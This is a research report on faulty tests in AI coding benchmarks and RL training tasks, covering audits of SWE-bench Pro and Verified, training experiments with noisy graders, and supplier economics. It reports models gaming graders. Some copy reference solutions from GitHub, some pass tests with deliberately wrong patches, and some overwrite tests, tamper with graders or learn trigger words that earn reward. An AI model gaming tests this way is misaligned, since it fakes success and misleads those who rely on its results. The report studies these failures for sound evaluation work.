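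In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1 per cent). The published estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two.

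Unlike the 59.4 per cent, these percentages are shares of the whole public set, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The filter relied on failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding strict tests than weak ones. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers chose low test coverage as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1 per cent.

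Models can pass some of the tasks counted as "broken". If all 200 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6 per cent, yet the best score by July was 80.3 per cent, so that model must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests would explain some of these passes and lucky guesses others. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

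OpenAI is less likely to have exaggerated the problem because retracting its own recommendation was embarrassing. But it also sells models that this benchmark scores, and it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. Other auditors reached similar conclusions. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or because the tests required the original developers' exact class names. Its author reported this in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

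### Scale's repairs

Scale responded in October 2026 with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper with Reflection. The paper cites the 30 per cent estimate and describes a revised benchmark of 642 tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, a combined 66 per cent.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
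| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The grading software or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66 per cent is not a defect rate. Most of the 228 repairs in the fifth row changed only grading files, for instance by making a script run one package's tests instead of the whole repository's. That change prevents out-of-memory crashes, but the original script may still have graded code correctly. The 15 "other" repairs corrected no defect.

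One audit used a language model to compare each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything. A second ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, and a judge model attributed each failure to either the agent or the task. The second audit found 39 tasks that appeared faulty and that the first had missed. One of these tasks called for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents reported "Sample.app", a reasonable reading of the instruction, but the test required "Sample". After the engineers added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had done before.

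Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking whether the 200 flagged tasks were faulty, and they left 45 unchanged because they found the complaints unfounded. The team accepted a repaired instruction only after a second engineer had solved the task blind.

Dan and colleagues present the revision as maintenance, since better agents reach faults that earlier ones did not. That explains why people noticed the faults in 2026, but the test that required "Sample" was already in the first release, even though Scale's reviewers had compared the tests with the task. If a supplier had delivered the same task for training in 2025, correct attempts would have received a reward of zero from the start.

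The revision also dealt with leaked solutions. One frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When the team blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

The repairs helped less with weak tests, because the engineers wrote no new tests and mostly discarded the tasks where they noticed a gap. The first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such gaps in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests. If a patch failed, the model received the error logs and tried again, for up to three rounds. The project's own tests then ran on each patch inside the task's container.

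At least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, which the first version reported as 28.5 per cent. On R2E-Gym, an open collection of training tasks, the model had one try at each task, and its patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks with a usable result. These two results give the range of 25 to 28.5 per cent.

But passing patches were counted as wrong mainly because the model had been told to write wrong ones. A later version checks whether each patch behaves differently from the reference solution when both run on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed the tests contained the correct fix, which leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. Rajan had not kept the R2E-Gym patches, so they could not be checked this way, and the figure of four in 16 may be too high.

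Even the corrected rate is only one of several for the same 49 tasks:

| Attacker and standard | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, wrong on an input that the issue itself describes | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 4, a human reader also calls the patch a hack | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4, any difference in behaviour from the reference solution | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without sight of the reference solution | 32.0% |
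| Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the reference solution (one run) | 57% |

A patch that differs from the reference solution on some unusual input may still be a valid fix, which is an argument for the stricter standards. But the stronger attacker found more gaps. The sample is also small, with 11 faulty tasks out of 49, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 13 to 36 per cent. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

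Rajan also compared these results with 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. If weak tests help models pass, models should score higher on tasks whose tests accept wrong patches. In the first version, models scored 14.1 percentage points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. In the later version, randomly chosen tasks produced a gap that large 8 per cent of the time, and removing the three mistaken tasks reduced the original gap to 7.6 points.

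The tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack gave a larger gap, 28.6 points, but most of it can be explained by how easy those tasks were. A task that is easy to pass with a correct patch is usually easy to pass with a wrong one too. Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests in some way on 32 tasks, and on 28 of those it could pass with a wrong patch. Combining three runs of the attacker still gave some sign that weak tests raise scores by more than the easiness of the tasks explains. The comparison used only the submissions' scores, so it cannot show how many of their passing patches were wrong.

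The same method found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-bench Pro. One task asked for a general way to rewrite search queries, and the patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The attacker had two tries, one with the information an agent normally gets and one with the tests visible. A model in training should not see the tests, so 23 per cent probably overstates the share of tasks it could exploit at first.

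Weak tests are easier to find than to fix. When Rajan had a model write additional tests, the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. Adding those 65 would have caused correct solutions to be rejected instead of incorrect ones being accepted. In one trial, a judge model rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one repair.

### Errors in ordinary attempts

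Because an attack shows what a grader permits but not what models actually submit in training, Rajan examined attempts that had already earned a reward, made by models that had not been told to cheat. In data from SWE-smith, the project that adds artificial bugs to working code, 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts (6.5 per cent) were wrong. In a sample from a collection published by the chipmaker Nvidia, 9 of 384 (2.3 per cent) were wrong. In two of those nine, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the reported bug still got the full reward.

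These are minimum figures, because the method counts a patch only after an executed test shows that it is wrong and several model judges confirm this. They are also much lower than the attack rates, as expected if most attempts at a task with weak tests are honest and correct.

Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro's tests. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), it had ten model configurations attempt each of 30 random tasks three times, then used a judge model to assess whether each patch solved the task. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5 per cent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 per cent of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts the total error rate at about a third of attempts, which suggests both percentages are shares of all attempts.

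On DeepSWE, Datacurve reported error rates of 0.3 per cent and 1.1 per cent. The comparison favours Datacurve, which made it, but an outside check partly supports the low rate of false positives. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent. Rajan also mentions another method, TestJack, which rejected 43.5 per cent of passing DeepSWE attempts, using different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. Because these results differ so widely, a supplier's claim about its error rate means little unless the supplier also gives the rule.

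### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, applied a stricter standard than a test suite in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models as if deciding whether to accept them. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

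The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 per cent. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches approved would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

That does not mean half of the rewards were false positives. The tests had accepted bad work only where a patch failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored project conventions that the instruction had not mentioned. The models also could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The study better supports the complaint by Barber and Denain's interviewee that tests cannot distinguish mediocre code from good code.

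The maintainers also looked at some patches that the tests had rejected, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. They counted only patches that were good enough to merge, which could exclude some functionally correct ones, so this result may not conflict with the 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19 per cent.

### Which figures can be compared

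| Audit | What it examined | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems | Tests or a description that make the problem nearly or entirely impossible | 82 problems |
| OpenAI, July | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 286 of them closely | Strict or weak tests, missing or misleading instructions | 200 or 249 tasks |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | The whole SWE-bench Pro set | The task is unsolvable | 15–24% of tasks |
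| Dan and colleagues | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Anything that led to a repair or removal | 480 tasks |
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | The tests accept a deliberately wrong patch | 11 tasks |
| Datacurve | Attempts at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | The verdict on an attempt is wrong | About a third of attempts |
| METR | Patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests | A maintainer would not merge the patch | About half |

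The counts for SWE-bench Pro are the most comparable. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 190 tasks, or 26 per cent of the public set, because of unstated requirements, contradictions or inadequate tests. The agents in OpenAI's July audit looked for much the same faults and found them in 27.4 per cent. The agreement may be partly luck, because OpenAI's audit excused an omission if a solver could reasonably infer the requirement from the code, while Scale's engineers added any tested behaviour that was missing from the instruction. Still, the true share is unlikely to be only a few per cent, since Scale, the supplier, itself reports about a quarter.

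For SWE-bench Verified, the 16 per cent of tasks with impossible demands and the 22 per cent with weak tests cannot be added together, because one task can have both faults and the second figure comes from only two repositories.

### From public to purchased tasks

No published audit covers tasks that a developer bought for training. The closest substitute is the 276 tasks that Scale built from startups' private code, because buyers reportedly want such code and the same supplier did the work. GPT-5 passed 15.7 per cent of those tasks but 41.8 per cent of the public ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. Stricter tests, vaguer instructions or the models' not having memorised the private code would also lower the score. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without access to the tasks.

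There are good reasons to expect purchased tasks to be worse than SWE-bench Pro's public set. Scale published that set under its own name, where every customer and competitor could inspect it, and about a quarter of the tasks were still faulty. A supplier that delivers thousands of cheap tasks confidentially has less money to spend on each and fewer people looking for mistakes. A sophisticated buyer may also check for the wrong thing. When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, it cited evidence that models had memorised less of it, and it examined the tests only later.

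Raw public tasks can be even worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) found that tests in SWE-Gym, an open training collection, wrongly rejected a valid solution in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks.

But buyers can do much to find such faults, and audits are now cheap compared with the tasks. Rajan's first audit cost about $6 in model fees for 50 tasks. The 404 hours that Scale's engineers spent would cost about $40,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, or $55 for each of the 731 original tasks. A purchased task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Buyers can also return faulty tasks, which users of a public benchmark cannot do.

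Tasks written specially for training, such as Mechanize's, may be better because their writers can design the tests along with the instruction. The attack that succeeded on 23 of 100 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks succeeded on only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, where task writers write their own graders. But Terminal-Bench's tasks are also harder to pass by any means, including hacking, which may explain the lower rate.

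A buyer's usual filters remove impossible tests more often than weak ones. A developer that drops every task its model never solves will remove many of the tasks with impossible tests, which were the most common fault in the February audit. A weak test raises the pass rate and makes the task look easier and more useful than it is, so the task usually stays. Purchased tasks that have been through such a filter could therefore have fewer false negatives than SWE-bench Pro had, but just as many false positives.

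## Training experiments: what faulty tests do to a model

An audit can count faulty tests, but it does not show what a model learns from them. To find out, researchers train copies of one model on the same tasks with different graders, then score every copy with a grader they trust. The published experiments use public or artificial tasks, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, a grader that reversed a fifth of its verdicts lowered the model's score by less than a point. In another, a grader that made few mistakes at the start ruined the model.

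### How a wrong program earns credit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, give the formula that the common group-relative method uses to turn rewards into a training signal:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

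Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the bill-splitting task. Two fix the rounding correctly and pass. A third is the one-cent fix, which is wrong but also passes. The other five fail. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77. Training reinforces the one-cent fix as strongly as each of the two correct ones.

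| What the grader does | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Accepts the one-cent fix | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one of the correct programs | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The weak test also cuts the correct programs' advantage by about a quarter, from the +1.73 they would otherwise get. A false negative does less damage on this task, because the rejected correct program gets only −0.38. But on an easy task where all eight programs are correct, if a flaky speed test rejects one, that program gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The formula gives the most weight to whichever result is rare in the group, so false positives matter most on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones.

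Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. This changes the amount of credit, but all accepted programs still get the same amount.

### Errors that occur by chance

Suppose the grader accepts any wrong program with probability a and rejects any correct one with probability b, regardless of how the model wrote it. If the model truly solves the task with probability p, then

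expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The constant a raises the reward of good and bad attempts alike, so it cancels out when the method subtracts the group mean. The remaining term is true success multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a at 10 per cent and b at 20 per cent, an improvement in true success from 25 to 50 per cent still raises the expected reward, but by 17.5 points instead of the 25 a perfect grader would give.

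Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this factor J and show that its sign decides whether the model learns. At zero, the grader accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, for example when it accepts 60 per cent of each, and the model drifts. Below zero, it accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones and the model gets worse. In the simplest version of their theory, the share of wrong attempts, w, changes at the rate

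−η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so J alone sets the direction. The last term is largest when half the attempts are wrong and vanishes when nearly all or nearly none are, which agrees with the buyers' preference for tasks of medium difficulty.

Rad and colleagues conclude that chance errors change how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome. They estimate that at a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. Their formulas suggest that the slowdown is greater late in training. Without false negatives, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so training ten times longer cuts it to a hundredth, compared with a tenth when there are false negatives.

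They tested the prediction on Python problems with a model of 3 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J. But developers train for a limited time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with a clean reward. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So the two kinds of error had different effects at the same J, even though both occurred at random.

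A grader that accepts a quarter of wrong programs and rejects a quarter of correct ones still has a J of 0.5. So if errors were random, even the defect rates auditors have found would mostly just increase the computing time a buyer needs for training.

A developer that knew the error rates could also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one correction that needs both rates and another that needs only the false-negative rate. The equation above shows why the first can work, since (reward − a)/(1 − a − b) equals the true reward on average. Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders in mathematics. But in a study where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, correction failed even with the exact error rates. A single average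 rate does not describe a grader that is always wrong about some answers and always right about others.

### Errors that recur on the same program

Most test suites behave in the latter way. They give the same code the same verdict every time, so more attempts do not average out the error. Suppose 15 per cent of a model's attempts at the bill-splitting task are correct, 5 per cent are the one-cent fix, and 80 per cent fail. The tests accept 5 of every 85 wrong attempts, about 6 per cent, so J is about 0.94 and the grader looks excellent. Training then eliminates the failing attempts. If the other two kinds grow in proportion, a quarter of all attempts end up as the one-cent fix. The tests now accept every remaining wrong program, so J has dropped to zero, although the tests have not changed. Since every attempt passes, the model also stops learning from the task.

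It could turn out worse than a quarter. Rad and colleagues show that when a task has several correct solutions, the one that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A grader that always accepts the one-cent fix treats it as another correct solution. If the model initially wrote that fix more often than any single correct program, the same mathematics would predict that it takes over. But this prediction is for one task in isolation, and a real model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, many of which will have tests that reject careless arithmetic.

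### Random reversals and learnable triggers

The best-known evidence that models tolerate faulty rewards comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. All three are affiliated with Handshake AI, a data company that sells environments and would benefit if buyers accepted the title's claim. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python exercises from the public MBPP collection. Each exercise has three tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In randomly chosen groups, they reversed every test result for every attempt.

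An early version of the paper reported little loss up to 15 per cent noise, and other researchers still cite that figure. In the revised version, which has more runs, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 separate exercises when trained with clean rewards. The average was less than a point lower at every noise level up to 20 per cent, about 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and much lower from 40 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at the lower noise levels. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

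Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error because it only flips the sign of every advantage in the group. At 20 per cent noise, four groups push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction, so 60 per cent of the signal survives on average. A flaky test, by contrast, fails some attempts in a group but not others, so it changes which programs look best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed single attempts or single test results instead of whole groups, 10 per cent noise lowered the best scores by 3 to 5 points, in one or two runs for each setting. These results are a better guide to flaky tests in purchased tasks than the headline result, and they are noticeably less reassuring.

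The experiment also penalized every answer without a properly marked block of code, and noise never affected this penalty. Many early answers did not finish within the length limit. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to format its answers.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704 and then got worse, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This suggests that the model was learning to get high scores from the judge rather than to write correct code, although there was only one run with each judge. The random reversals could not have produced this result, because they were drawn afresh each time and left no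 pattern for the model to learn. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such blind spots on purpose. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. With a perfect grader, the models improved from about 20 per cent correct to about 90 per cent. Random grading errors only delayed this improvement, as Rad and colleagues had predicted.

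A grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did far more harm, and how much depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached a final score of 85.6 per cent with a clean reward. With the faulty grader, it stalled at 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python". The model only had to begin its answers politely to include "Certainly", and it then did the arithmetic more or less as before. To include "python", it wrote Python-like code it could not run and then made up the output.

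Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect grader. A common trigger with a positive average tends to produce a plateau, because the model soon gets full marks for every answer and training stops improving it. A common trigger with a negative average produces collapse. Rare triggers with a negative average tend to disappear from the model's answers before training can reinforce them.

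A grader's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the model. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum in either direction, and training reached a plateau. Another accepted wrong answers on only one side of that sum. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse because training kept pushing its answers in the same direction. A supplier therefore can't show that its grader is safe to train on just by reporting a low false-positive rate on a sample of attempts.

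False negatives, even extreme ones, were much less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one filled its answers with repetitive words that made the language-detection software misidentify them. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though late, because they could get around the fault. But if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model can learn nothing in that subject.

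When a perfect grader was used for one training step in ten, progress was mostly just delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and the model usually still produced the trigger. Buyers might get similar protection from a delivery of faulty tasks by mixing in some carefully checked ones, though nobody has tested this with purchased tasks.

### Weak tests on short Python exercises

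*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested the effect of errors that were already in a widely used test suite, whereas Egashira's team had invented its grading errors. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the analysis before collecting the data. One copy of a model trained on 250 MBPP exercises with their original tests, about three per exercise. Another copy trained on the same exercises, but with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead of the originals. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training), for 400 steps each.

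Training with stronger tests made almost no difference to what the model could do. On exercises not used in training, the copy trained with stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the other copy (90 per cent interval −0.42 to +0.74). Both copies were scored with the stronger kind of test, which should have favoured the copy that had trained on it.

The original tests were flawed despite the small gap. They raised the reward during training by 8.37 points and accepted 2,821 attempts that the extra tests rejected. Zhang examined all of these attempts and found that 47.57 per cent contained wrong code. In others, the extra tests were at fault. For two more model families, the shares with wrong code were 45 and 63 per cent.

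False positives did not take over during training, although Rad's mathematics would allow it. They were as common in the first steps as later on, and they did not increase when the run was continued to twice its length. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, which training then rewarded. In the largest group of errors, the 55 wrong attempts were 55 different programs, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

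For a buyer, the most useful result may be that a check that took little compute predicted, before training, where false rewards would occur. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times and counted the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half the false rewards that the check predicts. However, the check requires a second, better set of tests, and a buyer that had those for a repository task could train on them instead.

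The models were very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote single functions. They had no repository to search and could not access the grader. Zhang claims nothing beyond this scale. There was also a hint of harm in the main model, which improved less on new exercises whose original tests were weak, but this effect did not clearly appear in the other two model families.

### Repairing repository tasks

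Gupta and Joshi found no study up to September 2026 that tested how faulty graders affect the training of agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, published that November by researchers at the chipmaker AMD and several universities, comes closest to the commercial trade. Its tasks come from the open collection SWE-Gym and have much the same form as those Turing sells by the thousand.

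The team had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine each check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model suspected that a check would reject correct work, an agent tested the suspicion by writing an alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed in the suspect detail. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the two models considered reasonable. The audit found 1,091 faulty tasks, 55 per cent of the 2,001 that reached this stage.

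Where possible, the team repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the tests required the exact wording of an error message. After the team added one sentence giving that wording, the model to be trained succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none. The team removed tasks that no change to the instruction could fix, such as those whose tests depended on a private name. It tried to repair 588 others, but succeeded with only 184 and removed the rest.

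Two of the researchers then checked a sample of the verdicts without knowing what the language models had decided. Both agreed with 33 of 45 findings that a test required something the task did not specify. Of 30 checks that the models had passed, one researcher raised this objection to three and the other to one. The audit therefore probably flagged some fair tasks as faulty, particularly ones that the model could sometimes solve.

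The team trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The first set contained original tasks, and the second contained audited tasks of about the same difficulty. The third added new tests to the audited tasks to catch false positives. The fourth left out every task the model never solves, a filter that many developers use. The scores are the percentage of attempts that solved tasks from other repositories.

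| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks dropped | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

The audited tasks produced nearly three times the gain of the original ones. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged across the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks beat every run on original tasks. The original set was better than a typical raw collection, because the team had already excluded tasks with vague instructions or known defects and had limited never-solved tasks to 15 per cent. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired instruction, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

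The usual filter, which drops tasks the model never solves, failed because it removed the faulty tasks that did the least harm. Of the original tasks that the model never solved, 74 per cent had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks removed 40 per cent of the faulty ones, but a task on which every attempt fails has no effect on the model. On the faulty tasks that remained, some attempts passed and others failed, and these tasks supplied about a fifth of all the groups of attempts from which the model learned.

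One task from the data library pandas was based on a report requesting a warning to users about an outdated way of passing in data, but the report did not specify the wording. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the original developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they had worded it differently, so training favoured the original wording. In another moto task, the tests required a change to a second function that the report never mentioned. Thirty of forty attempts made every change requested in the report but earned no reward. The only attempt that earned one had changed more than was requested.

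This suggests that false negatives can do more than slow a model down. On a set of 100 tasks that the team used to follow progress, the models trained on the original and audited tasks scored similarly for the first 40 steps. By step 80, the model trained on original tasks had fallen from a peak of 52.5 per cent to 48.0, while the one trained on audited tasks stood at 53.0. A buyer that stopped a trial early could have missed the difference.

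The added tests had a less visible effect. Before the team wrote them, 26 per cent of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks were demonstrably wrong because they broke something that had worked before. The new tests covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of such patches. They lowered the training reward on those tasks by 13 points, mainly by rejecting work the model would have produced anyway. The model hardly adapted to them, and its scores on the two benchmarks did not change by more than chance could explain.

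That result agrees with Zhang's but is weaker evidence that false positives are harmless, because the benchmarks score patches with their original tests. Many of those tests accept wrong code, so a model that had learned to write fewer hidden bugs might not score higher. The team also mentions a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, which found a benefit from stronger tests. That project used 4,889 tasks it had identified as having loose tests, but it made only single runs.

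### When the model learns to cheat

The false positives in the last two experiments came from honest attempts with bugs in them, not from cheating. Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a model that does learn to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also misbehaves in situations unrelated to the grader. Zhang notes that ordinary weak tests may not have this effect, because the model never does anything that looks like cheating, but the MBPP experiment did not test this.

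Gupta and Joshi describe later experiments by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) on how such habits start, in which models could overwrite the tests. Six models first learned to imitate recorded attempts, of which only 1.2 per cent contained a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the recordings, two also learned to hack, but their real performance stalled rather than collapsed. Removing recordings of attempts that had not truly solved the task prevented the inherited hacking. A few exploited environments could therefore contaminate the collection of a buyer who saves successful attempts to train later models.

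Hacking can also return after it seems to have stopped. In an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), also in the review, the model's early attempts to tamper with the grader failed and it stopped trying, but it later found a method that worked. One small model eventually hacked in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and truly solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. Hacking returned most readily when the model seldom earned rewards by solving problems honestly. The riskiest purchase would therefore be very hard tasks whose graders the agent can access, and buyers are asking for harder tasks.

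Repairing the grader afterwards may not undo the damage. Zhang reports that when Beigi and colleagues (2026) used a gold-standard reward in one part of an experiment, the rate of hacking fell to 3 per cent, but the model's underlying ability to hack persisted. Anyone who tested the finished model only by counting hacks would therefore think the problem was almost gone.

### Why the results differ

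The type of error explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Plesner's reversals followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to cause them. Zhang's weak tests rewarded different bugs in different exercises, so learning to write one bug did not help with the next function. Egashira's magic words worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use them on all problems. A fault shared by a whole commercial delivery is similar to the magic words. Examples are a thousand repositories that all contain the later version of the code, or a model judge that scores confident summaries higher. A missing test for 1,100 cents is closer to Zhang's case. A supplier with many unrelated small faults may do a model less harm than one with a single fault in the template it uses for every task.

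Model size matters too, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Egashira's smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters, about as many as Zhang's, and it still learned to exploit the grader because the exploit only required writing one word. Size should matter more when an exploit takes skill. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it. Commercial buyers train far larger models than any in these experiments, few of which exceeded 32 billion parameters. Those larger models can probably find exploits that a small model would miss, but they may also write fewer of the ordinary bugs that weak tests let through. False positives from bugs could therefore become rarer, while those from exploits could become more dangerous.

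Longer tasks can go wrong in more ways. An MBPP exercise asks for one function whose purpose fits in a sentence. In a repository task, the agent can break existing features or look for the answer in the files, and the instruction may leave out names and messages that the tests require. This may be why false negatives were so harmful in the SWE-Gym experiment and so mild in Egashira's arithmetic experiment. A model can learn once to answer in Chinese and then pass every time, but it cannot learn a general rule for guessing how a developer worded a warning, so passing such a task depends on luck or memory.

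Short training runs may miss further effects that appear later. The SWE-Gym runs lasted 80 steps and Zhang's lasted 400, while some of the failures in the review appeared only after 170 to 450 steps. A short run with a small model therefore cannot rule out a late collapse in a commercial run.

A clear improvement after training does not prove that the rewards were right. Gupta and Joshi discuss a study in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one factor may be that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, as did Mercor for its published training result. A gain after training on a supplier's tasks shows that the tasks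 helped, but not how many of the graders were faulty. The original SWE-Gym tasks also improved the model on average, and only the comparison with audited tasks showed how much more it could have learned.

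## Economic reasoning: what suppliers are paid to deliver

In the SWE-Gym experiment, a model learned much more from sound tasks than from faulty ones. Suppliers may still not deliver sound tasks, because every extra check costs them money that they recover only if customers can recognise better work and pay for it. Contracts are secret, so outsiders have to rely on prices, job advertisements and companies' descriptions of how they work. From these, they can infer which way a payment method pushes suppliers, but not how strongly any supplier responds.

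### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the founders of Mechanize predicted in August 2025 that buyers would soon pay far more for each task (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). For the same budget, a supplier can have engineers craft a few tasks or use software to generate many. The founders believe that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals.

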